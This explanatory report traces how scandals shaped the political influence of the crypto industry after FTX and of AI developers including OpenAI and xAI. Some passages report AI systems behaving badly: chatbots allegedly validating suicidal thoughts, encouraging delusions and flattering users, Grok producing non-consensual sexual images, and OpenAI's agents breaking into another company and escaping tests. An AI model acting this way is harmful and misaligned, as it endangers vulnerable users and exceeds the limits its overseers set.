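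- **$263 million** is what crypto super PACs were building up for the 2026 elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto’s Political Machine Amasses $263 Million to Rival Big Oil* (2025).

### The GENIUS Act

Donald Trump called bitcoin a scam in 2021, but he promoted it in his 2024 campaign and promised to fire Gensler. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, within six weeks of his return to office, and later dropped its cases against Kraken and Binance.

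Congress turned first to stablecoins, and Trump signed the GENIUS Act on 18 July 2025. It requires issuers to back every coin with cash, short-term government debt or similar safe assets, and to publish details of their reserves monthly. If an issuer goes bankrupt, coin holders have first claim on those reserves. Issuers may not pay interest, which banks had feared would draw away their deposits. A listed company outside finance needs the unanimous approval of three senior officials to issue a coin, a restriction that would have applied to Facebook's Libra.

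The law gave the industry official recognition but also imposed new duties on stablecoin issuers. The issuers' interests were mixed, because a company with safe reserves gains when the law excludes riskier rivals.

Democrats had some influence over the bill's text. In May 2025 they blocked it in the Senate, partly because the Trump family had its own stablecoin business. The sponsors then strengthened some of the bill's consumer protections but did not stop the president's family from profiting. The Senate passed the new version 68–30, with 18 Democrats in favour, and the House passed it 308–122, with 102 Democrats in favour.

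### The Clarity Act

The industry's larger aim was a market-structure law to settle which agency regulates which tokens and exchanges. The House passed one, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, in July 2025 by 294 to 134. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes a bill of more than 600 pages that would have split oversight between the SEC and the CFTC, with most going to the CFTC, the much smaller agency. Critics thought the industry was choosing the weaker regulator. Ryan VanGrack of Coinbase replied that tens of millions of Americans were investing without clear oversight.

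The crypto industry caused one of the delays. The GENIUS Act barred stablecoin issuers from paying interest, but exchanges could still pay customers rewards for holding stablecoins, and banks wanted the new bill to stop these rewards. In January 2026 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, withdrew his support for the bill over this and other clauses, and the Senate Banking Committee postponed its vote. One crypto company could still hold up a bill three years after FTX's failure, which was thought to have discredited the whole industry.

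Coinbase and its allies could not get the bill through the full Senate. Democrats delayed the vote past the August recess, according to *Crypto Democrats Are Ghosting the Industry* (Davis-Diver, 2026). On 15 September the Senate voted 49–50 on advancing the bill, which needed 60 votes. *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (CBS News, 2026) reports that all the Democrats and four Republicans voted no. One of the four, Thom Tillis, switched his vote for procedural reasons. The other three were worried about lending by community banks, according to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026).

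Davis-Diver, a harsh critic of the industry, argues that its association with Trump had "poisoned" its political operation. Here the associative risk came from the industry's most powerful ally, not from FTX. Trump's support had ended the SEC's lawsuits, but his family's crypto businesses made it harder for Democrats to vote for a bill that might enrich him.

The CLARITY Act was still pending in November. Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of its main Republican supporters, said it now closed a loophole that Democrats had complained about (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). An industry study called passage before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 possible but unlikely (Bulusu, 2026, *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*). In the meantime, companies were looking to the SEC and the CFTC for rules (PYMNTS, 2026,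 *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC*). Such rules can come sooner than a law, but a later president's appointees can reverse them.

### The 2026 elections

Crypto super PACs spent more than $170 million of their approximately $260 million on the 2026 midterms (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). Fairshake and its affiliates spent $154.5 million of this and had $67.4 million left. Davis-Diver's total for the industry was already $206 million in September, probably because it counts what companies gave to political groups instead of what the groups had spent.

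Sherrod Brown was again the most expensive target. Crypto groups spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, but he won. Bryan Steil, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat. The industry did help Pete Ricketts, an ally on the Senate Banking Committee, keep his Nebraska seat by spending $13.5 million against his independent challenger.

A Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. It had advertised a similar success rate, 91%, after the 2024 elections. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half its money went to losing causes. Supporting likely winners may still earn their gratitude, but it is weak evidence that the money can defeat anyone. White thinks the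 industry's power depended heavily on legislators' fear, and that legislators now have much less to fear.

### Whether money explains the recovery

The industry's best evidence for Armstrong's claim to Axios that "money moves the needle" was Brown's defeat in 2024, but he lost by less than four percentage points in Ohio, which Trump won by 11. Brown would have lost his chairmanship even if he had kept his seat, because Republicans won a 53-seat Senate majority that year. In 2026 crypto groups spent about 60% more on the Ohio race and lost. The national mood had turned against Republicans by then, which may explain the loss, but the national mood could also explain the 2024 result, which is a reason to doubt that crypto money decided it.

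Votes in the House are a better test, because members considered similar market-structure bills before and after the 2024 elections. In May 2024, 71 of the 204 Democrats who voted (35%) supported Thompson's bill. In July 2025, 78 of 212 (37%) supported the Clarity Act. Almost every Republican voted yes both times. Party therefore predicted these votes much better than the election spending in between did. However, Fairshake had already spent $10 million against Porter before the first vote, so members may already have feared becoming targets. Trump's businesses also gave Democrats a new reason to oppose the second bill, which could have hidden some of the spending's effect.

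Senators Slotkin and Gallego each received about $10 million of help from Fairshake, and both voted for the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law. But both then joined every other Democrat in voting against advancing the Clarity Act. Fairshake had chosen to support candidates who were already friendly to crypto, so their votes for the GENIUS Act are weak evidence that it changed their minds.

This fits older research on campaign donations. In 2003, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of money and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the tests, donations had no clear effect or seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect. Legislators' party and beliefs explained far more of how they voted. Those studies covered ordinary donations, which are much smaller than what a super PAC can spend against a candidate.

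The change of president explains the end of the SEC's lawsuits better than Fairshake, which stayed out of the presidential race. Crypto companies supported Trump in other ways, with Ripple giving about $5 million to his inaugural fund and Coinbase giving $1 million. But the industry had won important court rulings, approval for bitcoin funds and a vote in the House before he was elected.

Money probably mattered most in making Democrats willing to negotiate. Before the 2024 elections, a Democrat had little to lose by opposing crypto companies. After Brown's defeat, opposing them looked politically risky, and enough Democrats wanted a reasonable stablecoin law that the two sides could agree on one. In September 2026, when the party had a stronger reason to refuse, the threat of spending did not persuade any Democratic senator.

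### Pandemics and AI safety

FTX's collapse also affected people working on catastrophic risks. Bankman-Fried was part of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good. His FTX Future Fund had committed about $130 million by the end of June 2022, partly for work on pandemics and the dangers of advanced AI. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and many organisations never received money they had been promised.

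Other recipients of FTX's money had to decide whether to return it. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a group of charities at the centre of effective altruism, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, everything it had received from the company in 2022.

Pandemic policy had depended more directly on Bankman-Fried's political money. His brother Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, which lobbied Congress for $30 billion to prevent future outbreaks. A related super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent more than $10 million to help Carrick Flynn, a researcher on catastrophic risks, in a Democratic primary in Oregon in May 2022. Flynn lost badly. The money had become a liability six months before the fraud became public, as local critics asked why a crypto billionaire was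 so interested in the seat.

Gabe Bankman-Fried resigned after the collapse, and the lobbying campaign faded. Congress never provided the $30 billion, but it had been reluctant to spend that much even before the collapse. In December 2022, weeks after the bankruptcy, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness. Legislators seem to have judged the policy separately from its disgraced supporter.

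Sam Bankman-Fried had also funded AI safety, which gained attention after his fall. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and officials suddenly wanted advice about AI. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had received $6.5 million from FTX's charitable arm. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, but a Senate subcommittee still invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify that July.

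Opponents of AI-safety laws still bring up Bankman-Fried when they attack effective altruism, so the association does some harm. Losing his money did more immediate harm, but other wealthy donors, especially the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, kept giving, which limited the damage to AI safety. For both crypto and AI safety, legislators' goals at the time seem to have mattered more than who had paid the advocates.

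### Why the industry outlived FTX

The rest of the industry could blame Bankman-Fried for the fraud in a way that FTX could not. Uber's new chief executive had promised better behaviour in London, but FTX had no business left to reform, and its new managers were there to repay creditors. Coinbase and the other exchanges could correctly say that they had not taken their customers' money, and some had opposed Bankman-Fried's bill while he was still popular. Supporters of decentralised finance even treated his failure as proof that people should not trust a central company to hold their tokens. Schwartz reported that Miller Whitehouse-Levine of the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, called it "a complete vindication".

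FTX's customers lost their money mainly because executives misused it, which can also happen at a firm that deals in shares or gold. A rival could therefore distinguish itself from FTX by showing that it had kept its customers' money safe. That defence would have been less convincing if the harm had come from the technology that all the companies used.

Many of the people and ideas behind FTX's bill also survived. Boozman became chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee in 2025, and in January 2026 the committee approved a new crypto bill that again gave the CFTC the leading role. The House's Clarity Act also favoured the CFTC, but it protected many software developers from the duties that would apply to an exchange. FTX's rivals had demanded that protection in 2022, and they were better placed to get it into the text once Bankman-Fried was gone.

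## OpenAI, deaths linked to ChatGPT, and state AI laws

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and other families soon did the same. At the time, California was finishing a law on catastrophic risk from AI, and New York's governor was deciding whether to sign one. Both laws ended up milder than their drafts. They should have become tougher on OpenAI if deaths linked to a chatbot weaken a company's influence over other safety rules.

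### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had died that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the family's law firm, Edelson (2026), the complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

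OpenAI published a blog post that day about improving how ChatGPT handles people in crisis, and introduced parental controls a month later. In court that November, it denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had been at risk before he used the chatbot, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

It is hard to judge from the number of deaths whether ChatGPT caused any of them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide whatever a chatbot told them, so the families rely on transcripts of particular conversations. But the estimate makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen such conversations.

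Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy put 13 cases under common management at the end of January 2026. They include the Raines' case and one about a man who killed his mother and himself. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thinking, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order lets the parties share evidence and argue common legal questions once, but does not decide liability.

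Families were still suing in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, filed three cases that it expected to join the San Francisco proceeding. One was over the death of Mathias Habib, who was 15. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that another family blamed ChatGPT for the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy, and alleged that it had designed a schedule for reducing her medication.

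Other suits concern shootings. In February 2026 an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. OpenAI had earlier closed the attacker's ChatGPT account over conversations about violence, and has acknowledged that it did not alert the police. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised publicly in the week before Edelson filed suits over the attack. OpenAI is contesting a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The state of Florida has also sued the company and Altman.

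### How officials responded

Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025, alongside Megan Garcia, whose son had died after using a chatbot from another company, Character.AI. Hours earlier, Altman had announced that OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages. The next month, Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban minors' access to companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner.

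Two attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, had more immediate power over the company. OpenAI began as a charity, and it needed them not to oppose its plan to reorganise its business. On 5 September they wrote to its board that the deaths had shaken public confidence in the company. They let the plan go ahead in late October, on conditions. The charity's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model, and on safety matters the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits.

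Those conditions apply to catastrophic risk as well as to teenagers, so the deaths may have helped increase outside control over OpenAI's most advanced work. It is unclear how much they helped, because Bonta and Jennings began examining the company before the Raines sued, the committee already existed, and OpenAI had promised in May that the charity would stay in control.

In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They asked for independent audits and a system for reporting incidents, two measures that campaigners also want for managing catastrophic risk.

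Thirty-five Members of Congress (2026), all Democrats, wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind on 4 June 2026 about reports linking their chatbots to shootings and suicides. They addressed OpenAI's copy to Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety and security committee. They asked for a staff briefing and written answers within two weeks on past investigations, minors' data, testing before release, and when the companies tell the police about dangerous users. Such a briefing gives a company access to officials, but mainly to answer for harm. Valerie Foushee, who led the letter, also co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, so at least one signatory deals with OpenAI on broader rules.

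Politically connected people still seem willing to work for OpenAI. In September 2026 it hired Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, to run its policy work in the Northeast. It also hired a Republican from Meta for the Southeast (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*). Meta, by contrast, had struggled to recruit a prominent Democrat after its own scandal.

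### California's laws on chatbots and children

California's legislature was working on chatbot bills before the Raines sued. One of the two main bills, SB 243 by Steve Padilla, became law on 13 October 2025. It requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. Common Sense Media, a large child-advocacy group, had withdrawn its support after late amendments weakened the bill.

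The group preferred AB 1064, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or cause certain other harms. Technology trade associations opposed it. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, saying it might lead to a complete ban on minors' use of such products. Seven weeks after the Raines sued, the industry had still avoided AB 1064 and gotten a weaker version of SB 243.

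Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI responded with its own. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) reported that the two agreed on 9 January 2026 to combine their measures as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The combined measure centred on parental controls and would have required companies to alert parents to certain warning signs. As with California's 2018 privacy law, the threat of a public vote gave OpenAI a reason to negotiate. OpenAI also gained a respected partner, whose head called the compromise "the strongest youth AI safety measure in the nation's history."

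The legislature eventually set the rules through SB 1119, which Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks wrote and Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law, named after Adam Raine, limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) adds that operators need independent child-safety audits, and that a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue. None of the other AI and privacy bills the law firm reviewed created a new right to sue.

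OpenAI had written to Newsom on 28 August to support the bill. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119* (2026) lists the provisions the company backed, including age checks, audits and tools for parents, but leaves out families' right to sue. OpenAI also praised the bill's authors for preserving "responsible uses of memory", the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, and hoped for chances to "improve key provisions" later.

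The deaths probably reduced OpenAI's influence in California. A year after Newsom's veto, the company was supporting a law that required audits, allowed private lawsuits, and was named after the boy whose parents were suing OpenAI. But the company still seems to have had some say over the text, since the new law lets teenagers keep using ChatGPT, which was the main point in dispute in 2025.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

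California's first bill on catastrophic AI risk, proposed by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required safety testing for some models before release. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, relied mainly on transparency, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

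New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that removed that ban and brought the bill much closer to SB 53.

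| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
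| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the state's public-records law does not cover the incident reports, so the public may never see them.

OpenAI's main request in California was that the state treat a frontier developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made this request in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, two weeks before the Raines sued.

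The final law grants a small part of this. State officials may let companies report incidents under a federal standard instead, if one exists that is at least as strict. OpenAI welcomed this clause as a path towards harmonising state and federal rules. Signing the European code, however, does not exempt a company from any of the law's requirements.

In early September 2025, within two weeks of the Raines' suit, Wiener also removed a requirement for independent audits, a larger change in the industry's favor that was not in Lehane's letter. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the law. Many companies and trade associations wanted less regulation, so the change can't be credited to OpenAI alone. Wiener also had to satisfy a governor who had already vetoed one of his bills.

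OpenAI wanted New York's law to match California's, and Hochul's amendments brought the two mostly into line. Curi writes that OpenAI has "successfully influenced" both laws. Lehane also counts both as successes, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026), though a lobbyist has reason to claim credit for a result that others also wanted. The sponsors won back some provisions, including the shorter reporting deadline and the new office.

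### Whether the deaths affected these laws

Wiener dropped the audits from SB 53 despite the Raine case, and Hochul softened the RAISE Act after three more months of lawsuits and bad publicity. A legislator who distrusted OpenAI because of the case would have had good reason to keep the audits, just as London's transport authority insisted on independent checks of Uber.

No public evidence shows that the deaths changed any votes on either law. They could not have affected the main vote in New York, because the legislature passed the bill before the Raines sued. The sponsors mostly cited weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

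Some child-safety campaigners supported the laws on catastrophic risk, but not because of the Raine case. A 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis lists Common Sense Media among SB 53's supporters, and the committee considered the bill in July, the month before the suit was filed.

Some politicians have also worked on both subjects. On 29 September 2025, less than two weeks after the Senate hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to require developers to submit advanced AI to federal testing for dangers such as loss of control. The two senators had already proposed licensing powerful AI models in 2023, though the parents' testimony may have added to their determination. Bauer-Kahan, who worked on California's chatbot laws, introduced a bill on AI auditors in early 2025, before the first ChatGPT death suit.

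Public anger over harm to children has sometimes protected only child-safety laws. In December 2025, Donald Trump signed an order seeking a federal law that would preempt, or override, state AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the order as part of a campaign against regulation that the administration considered burdensome. The order exempted state child-safety laws from the proposed override, but not SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which address catastrophic risk. A politician can therefore respond to the deaths and still oppose rules on catastrophic risk.

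### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped found a super PAC called Leading the Future. The group announced more than $100 million in commitments in the same week that the Raines filed their suit. Brockman and his wife Anna gave it $25 million in 2025. The other main backer was the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had also funded the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake. Leading the Future wants a national framework for AI that would override many state laws.

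In November 2025 Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, the state assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores was running in a Democratic primary for a congressional seat covering part of Manhattan, and the group's Democratic affiliate spent heavily against him. Some of its advertisements attacked his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, instead of his views on AI. Fairshake had used the same tactic, but here Bores had an obvious reply, because Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, had co-founded Palantir.

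Bores used the attacks to raise money and to present himself as the candidate AI investors feared. The June 2026 primary was a poor test of how many votes the AI money could change, because his rivals included a grandson of John F. Kennedy and a candidate endorsed by the retiring congressman. The effect of the attacks on other legislators may matter more, because anyone thinking of sponsoring a similar bill now knows that it could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising.

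Brockman has described his political donations as personal, but critics connect them with the company. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) discusses the super PAC's campaign for preemption alongside OpenAI's request for a tougher law in California. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails".

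In early 2026, campaigners urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly because Brockman had given $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump. Here political spending contributed to a consumer boycott, the reverse of the pattern in McDonnell and Werner's study, where boycotts affected companies' political activity.

OpenAI had already angered supporters of SB 53 in 2025, when its lawyers subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for the bill. The subpoena was part of the company's legal fight with Elon Musk. Calvin said the lawyers had demanded his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing the group.

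OpenAI lost some credibility with campaigners and commentators over all this, but there is little sign that it lost influence over officials. Hochul agreed to the softer RAISE Act a month after Leading the Future attacked its sponsor. Calvin told Politico in 2026 that he was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that required independent audits.

### The endorsements of September 2026

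OpenAI had been moving towards supporting stricter state laws for months, though not consistently. In April 2026 it backed a bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. By May it supported the Illinois audit bill, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company during a test without triggering the law's reporting rules. OpenAI now wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to protect them better against theft and escape. Calvin found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because many legislators still did not realise that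 a model could be dangerous before its release.

The request came ten days before the end of the legislative session. On 9 September Lehane was still calling for companies to notify the victims of such break-ins, this time mainly in the context of federal rules. That day he announced OpenAI's support for four other California bills, in Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*:

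- **SB 813** sets criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI systems. Newsom signed it on 9 September.
- **AB 1405** creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and sets standards for their independence. Newsom signed it on the same day.
- **SB 1119**, the chatbot law named after Adam Raine, followed on 10 September.
- **AB 1864** requires companies that make genetic material to follow screening standards, including checks on their customers. Newsom signed it on 30 September.

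Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, but did not say which ones. He said the company had reconsidered because of a "recent jump in capabilities".

All four bills had already passed the legislature when he made the announcement, so OpenAI's support can't have won them any votes there. Newsom had probably decided on the first two before he read the announcement, but it could still have made a veto of the last bill less likely. OpenAI's support also set it apart from some of the industry. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two audit bills because it feared that California would create its own standards while national and international ones were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

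When Newsom signed the audit bills, he mentioned "concerns raised in recent incidents" but did not say which incidents he meant, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Nine days later, he ordered state agencies to draft AI safety rules, reviving the idea of a "kill switch" from the 2024 bill he had vetoed. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributed that order to alarm over rogue AI. Escapes by AI agents from tests are a more direct explanation for new rules on catastrophic risk than deaths linked to a chatbot.

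### Why OpenAI changed its position

If OpenAI had lost bargaining power, it would have had to accept laws it could no longer stop. This explanation fits the chatbot law best, because OpenAI supported the bill only days before the session ended, after a year of lawsuits and the threat of a ballot measure. It fits the laws on catastrophic risk less well, because OpenAI and its allies did well in both California and New York in the four months after the Raines sued. By 2026 the company may have been weaker on catastrophic risk too, but the break-in and growing public unease about AI would explain that even without the deaths.

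Lehane's explanation is that the risk has grown, and some of what OpenAI did that summer supports him. The Next Web reported that the company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Those steps cost money, which makes the warning more believable. The proposed changes to SB 53 are weaker evidence because OpenAI was already paying for better monitoring, so a legal duty would have raised its costs less than those of a rival that had not started.

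Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the changes could create a "moat" around established companies, though he thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that would hurt small ones. But SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and Lehane wants federal rules to cover only a handful of laboratories. These limits would protect most start-ups but could still favour OpenAI over a smaller frontier developer.

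OpenAI wanted federal rules before either the deaths or the break-in. Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025 that OpenAI wanted the federal government to override state AI laws and offer companies a voluntary arrangement instead. After the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws that July, OpenAI began promoting what Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar laws until Congress can turn them into a national standard. Lehane (2026) described the strategy in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* a few days before the break-in became public.

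OpenAI's wish for one national standard explains why it supports state laws that resemble one another and prefers technical assessments to take place at the federal level. It has also warned states against "mission creep" into highly technical reviews and national security, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. But wanting one standard can't explain why the rules OpenAI supports have become stricter, from a voluntary arrangement in 2025 to mandatory audits in 2026. The break-in can't fully explain the change either, since OpenAI had supported audits in Illinois two months earlier.

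The most plausible account is that OpenAI has wanted a single national standard throughout, and has accepted stricter terms as its models became more dangerous and looser terms became harder to get. The deaths had the most effect on the terms covering children. A federal bill that set minimum standards and let states go further would test this account. OpenAI could support such a bill if its main concern were safety, but the bill would not provide the uniform rules OpenAI has sought since 2025.

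## Consumer scandals and government access at xAI and Anthropic

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, caused an international scandal in January 2026 when its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells mainly to businesses, had faced nothing similar. If a developer's consumer record decided its access to government, officials in Washington should have kept their distance from xAI and gone on listening to Anthropic. By early March, however, the Pentagon had agreed to use Grok in classified systems and had declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain.

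### The Grok images

In late December 2025, Musk's social network X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok. Users began asking Grok to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and it posted the results, including some pictures of children, publicly under the original photographs.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, classified a sample of 20,000 Grok images. It estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not examine the prompts, so its total may include images of people who don't exist or who had agreed to the images. The New York Times separately estimated that Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

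xAI responded slowly. Musk joked about some of the pictures, then said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister's office called insulting to victims. Five days later X said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes for any user. Reuters found in early February that Grok would still sometimes make such images, even when reporters told it that the subject had not consented.

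### Blocks, investigations and new laws

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia and the Philippines soon did the same. All three lifted their blocks within about three weeks, after xAI promised better safeguards.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. Ministers brought into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent, which Parliament had passed the year before. They also promised to ban tools made for undressing people in photographs. In February the government said it would make all chatbots follow the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. The rules would also apply to xAI's rivals, including companies whose products had never created intimate images without consent.

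The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, having fined X €120 million for other breaches the month before. French police searched X's Paris offices in February. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to amend the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Anger about Grok helped to produce this ban, but it did not stop the negotiators from postponing many of the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI in the same package.

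California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating xAI on 14 January and sent it a formal demand to stop two days later. The state's stronger law on sexual deepfakes, passed before the scandal, had taken effect only that month.

### xAI's standing in Washington

Grok caused a scandal in July 2025 when it praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X, and xAI apologised. Less than a week later, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

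The civilian side of the government was more cautious. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys software for federal agencies, dropped xAI from a planned deal after the Hitler posts, according to Wired. In late August the White House told the GSA to put Grok back "ASAP", and in September the GSA agreed to offer Grok to any federal agency for 42 cents. The exclusion lasted only a few weeks, but it is the clearest sign that a consumer controversy reduced xAI's access in Washington.

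The images of January 2026 had even less effect on xAI's access to government. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks, including classified ones. In February xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems for any lawful purpose. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials at several agencies had raised concerns about Grok's safety and reliability. The Pentagon went ahead even though Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned its decision and campaign groups asked the White House budget office to suspend Grok across the government.

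xAI also took part in federal work on the most serious risks. In May 2026 it signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models for dangers to national security. Such an agreement exposes a company to scrutiny as well as giving it a hearing, but it means that the scandal had not made federal testers unwilling to deal with xAI.

xAI sued Colorado in April over an act meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. In May, before the act took effect, Colorado replaced it with a milder one. Other companies and the state's governor had wanted to weaken the act since 2024, so its replacement is weak evidence of xAI's own power to block a rule. The Justice Department's support is better evidence of xAI's influence after the scandal, which had happened three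 months earlier.

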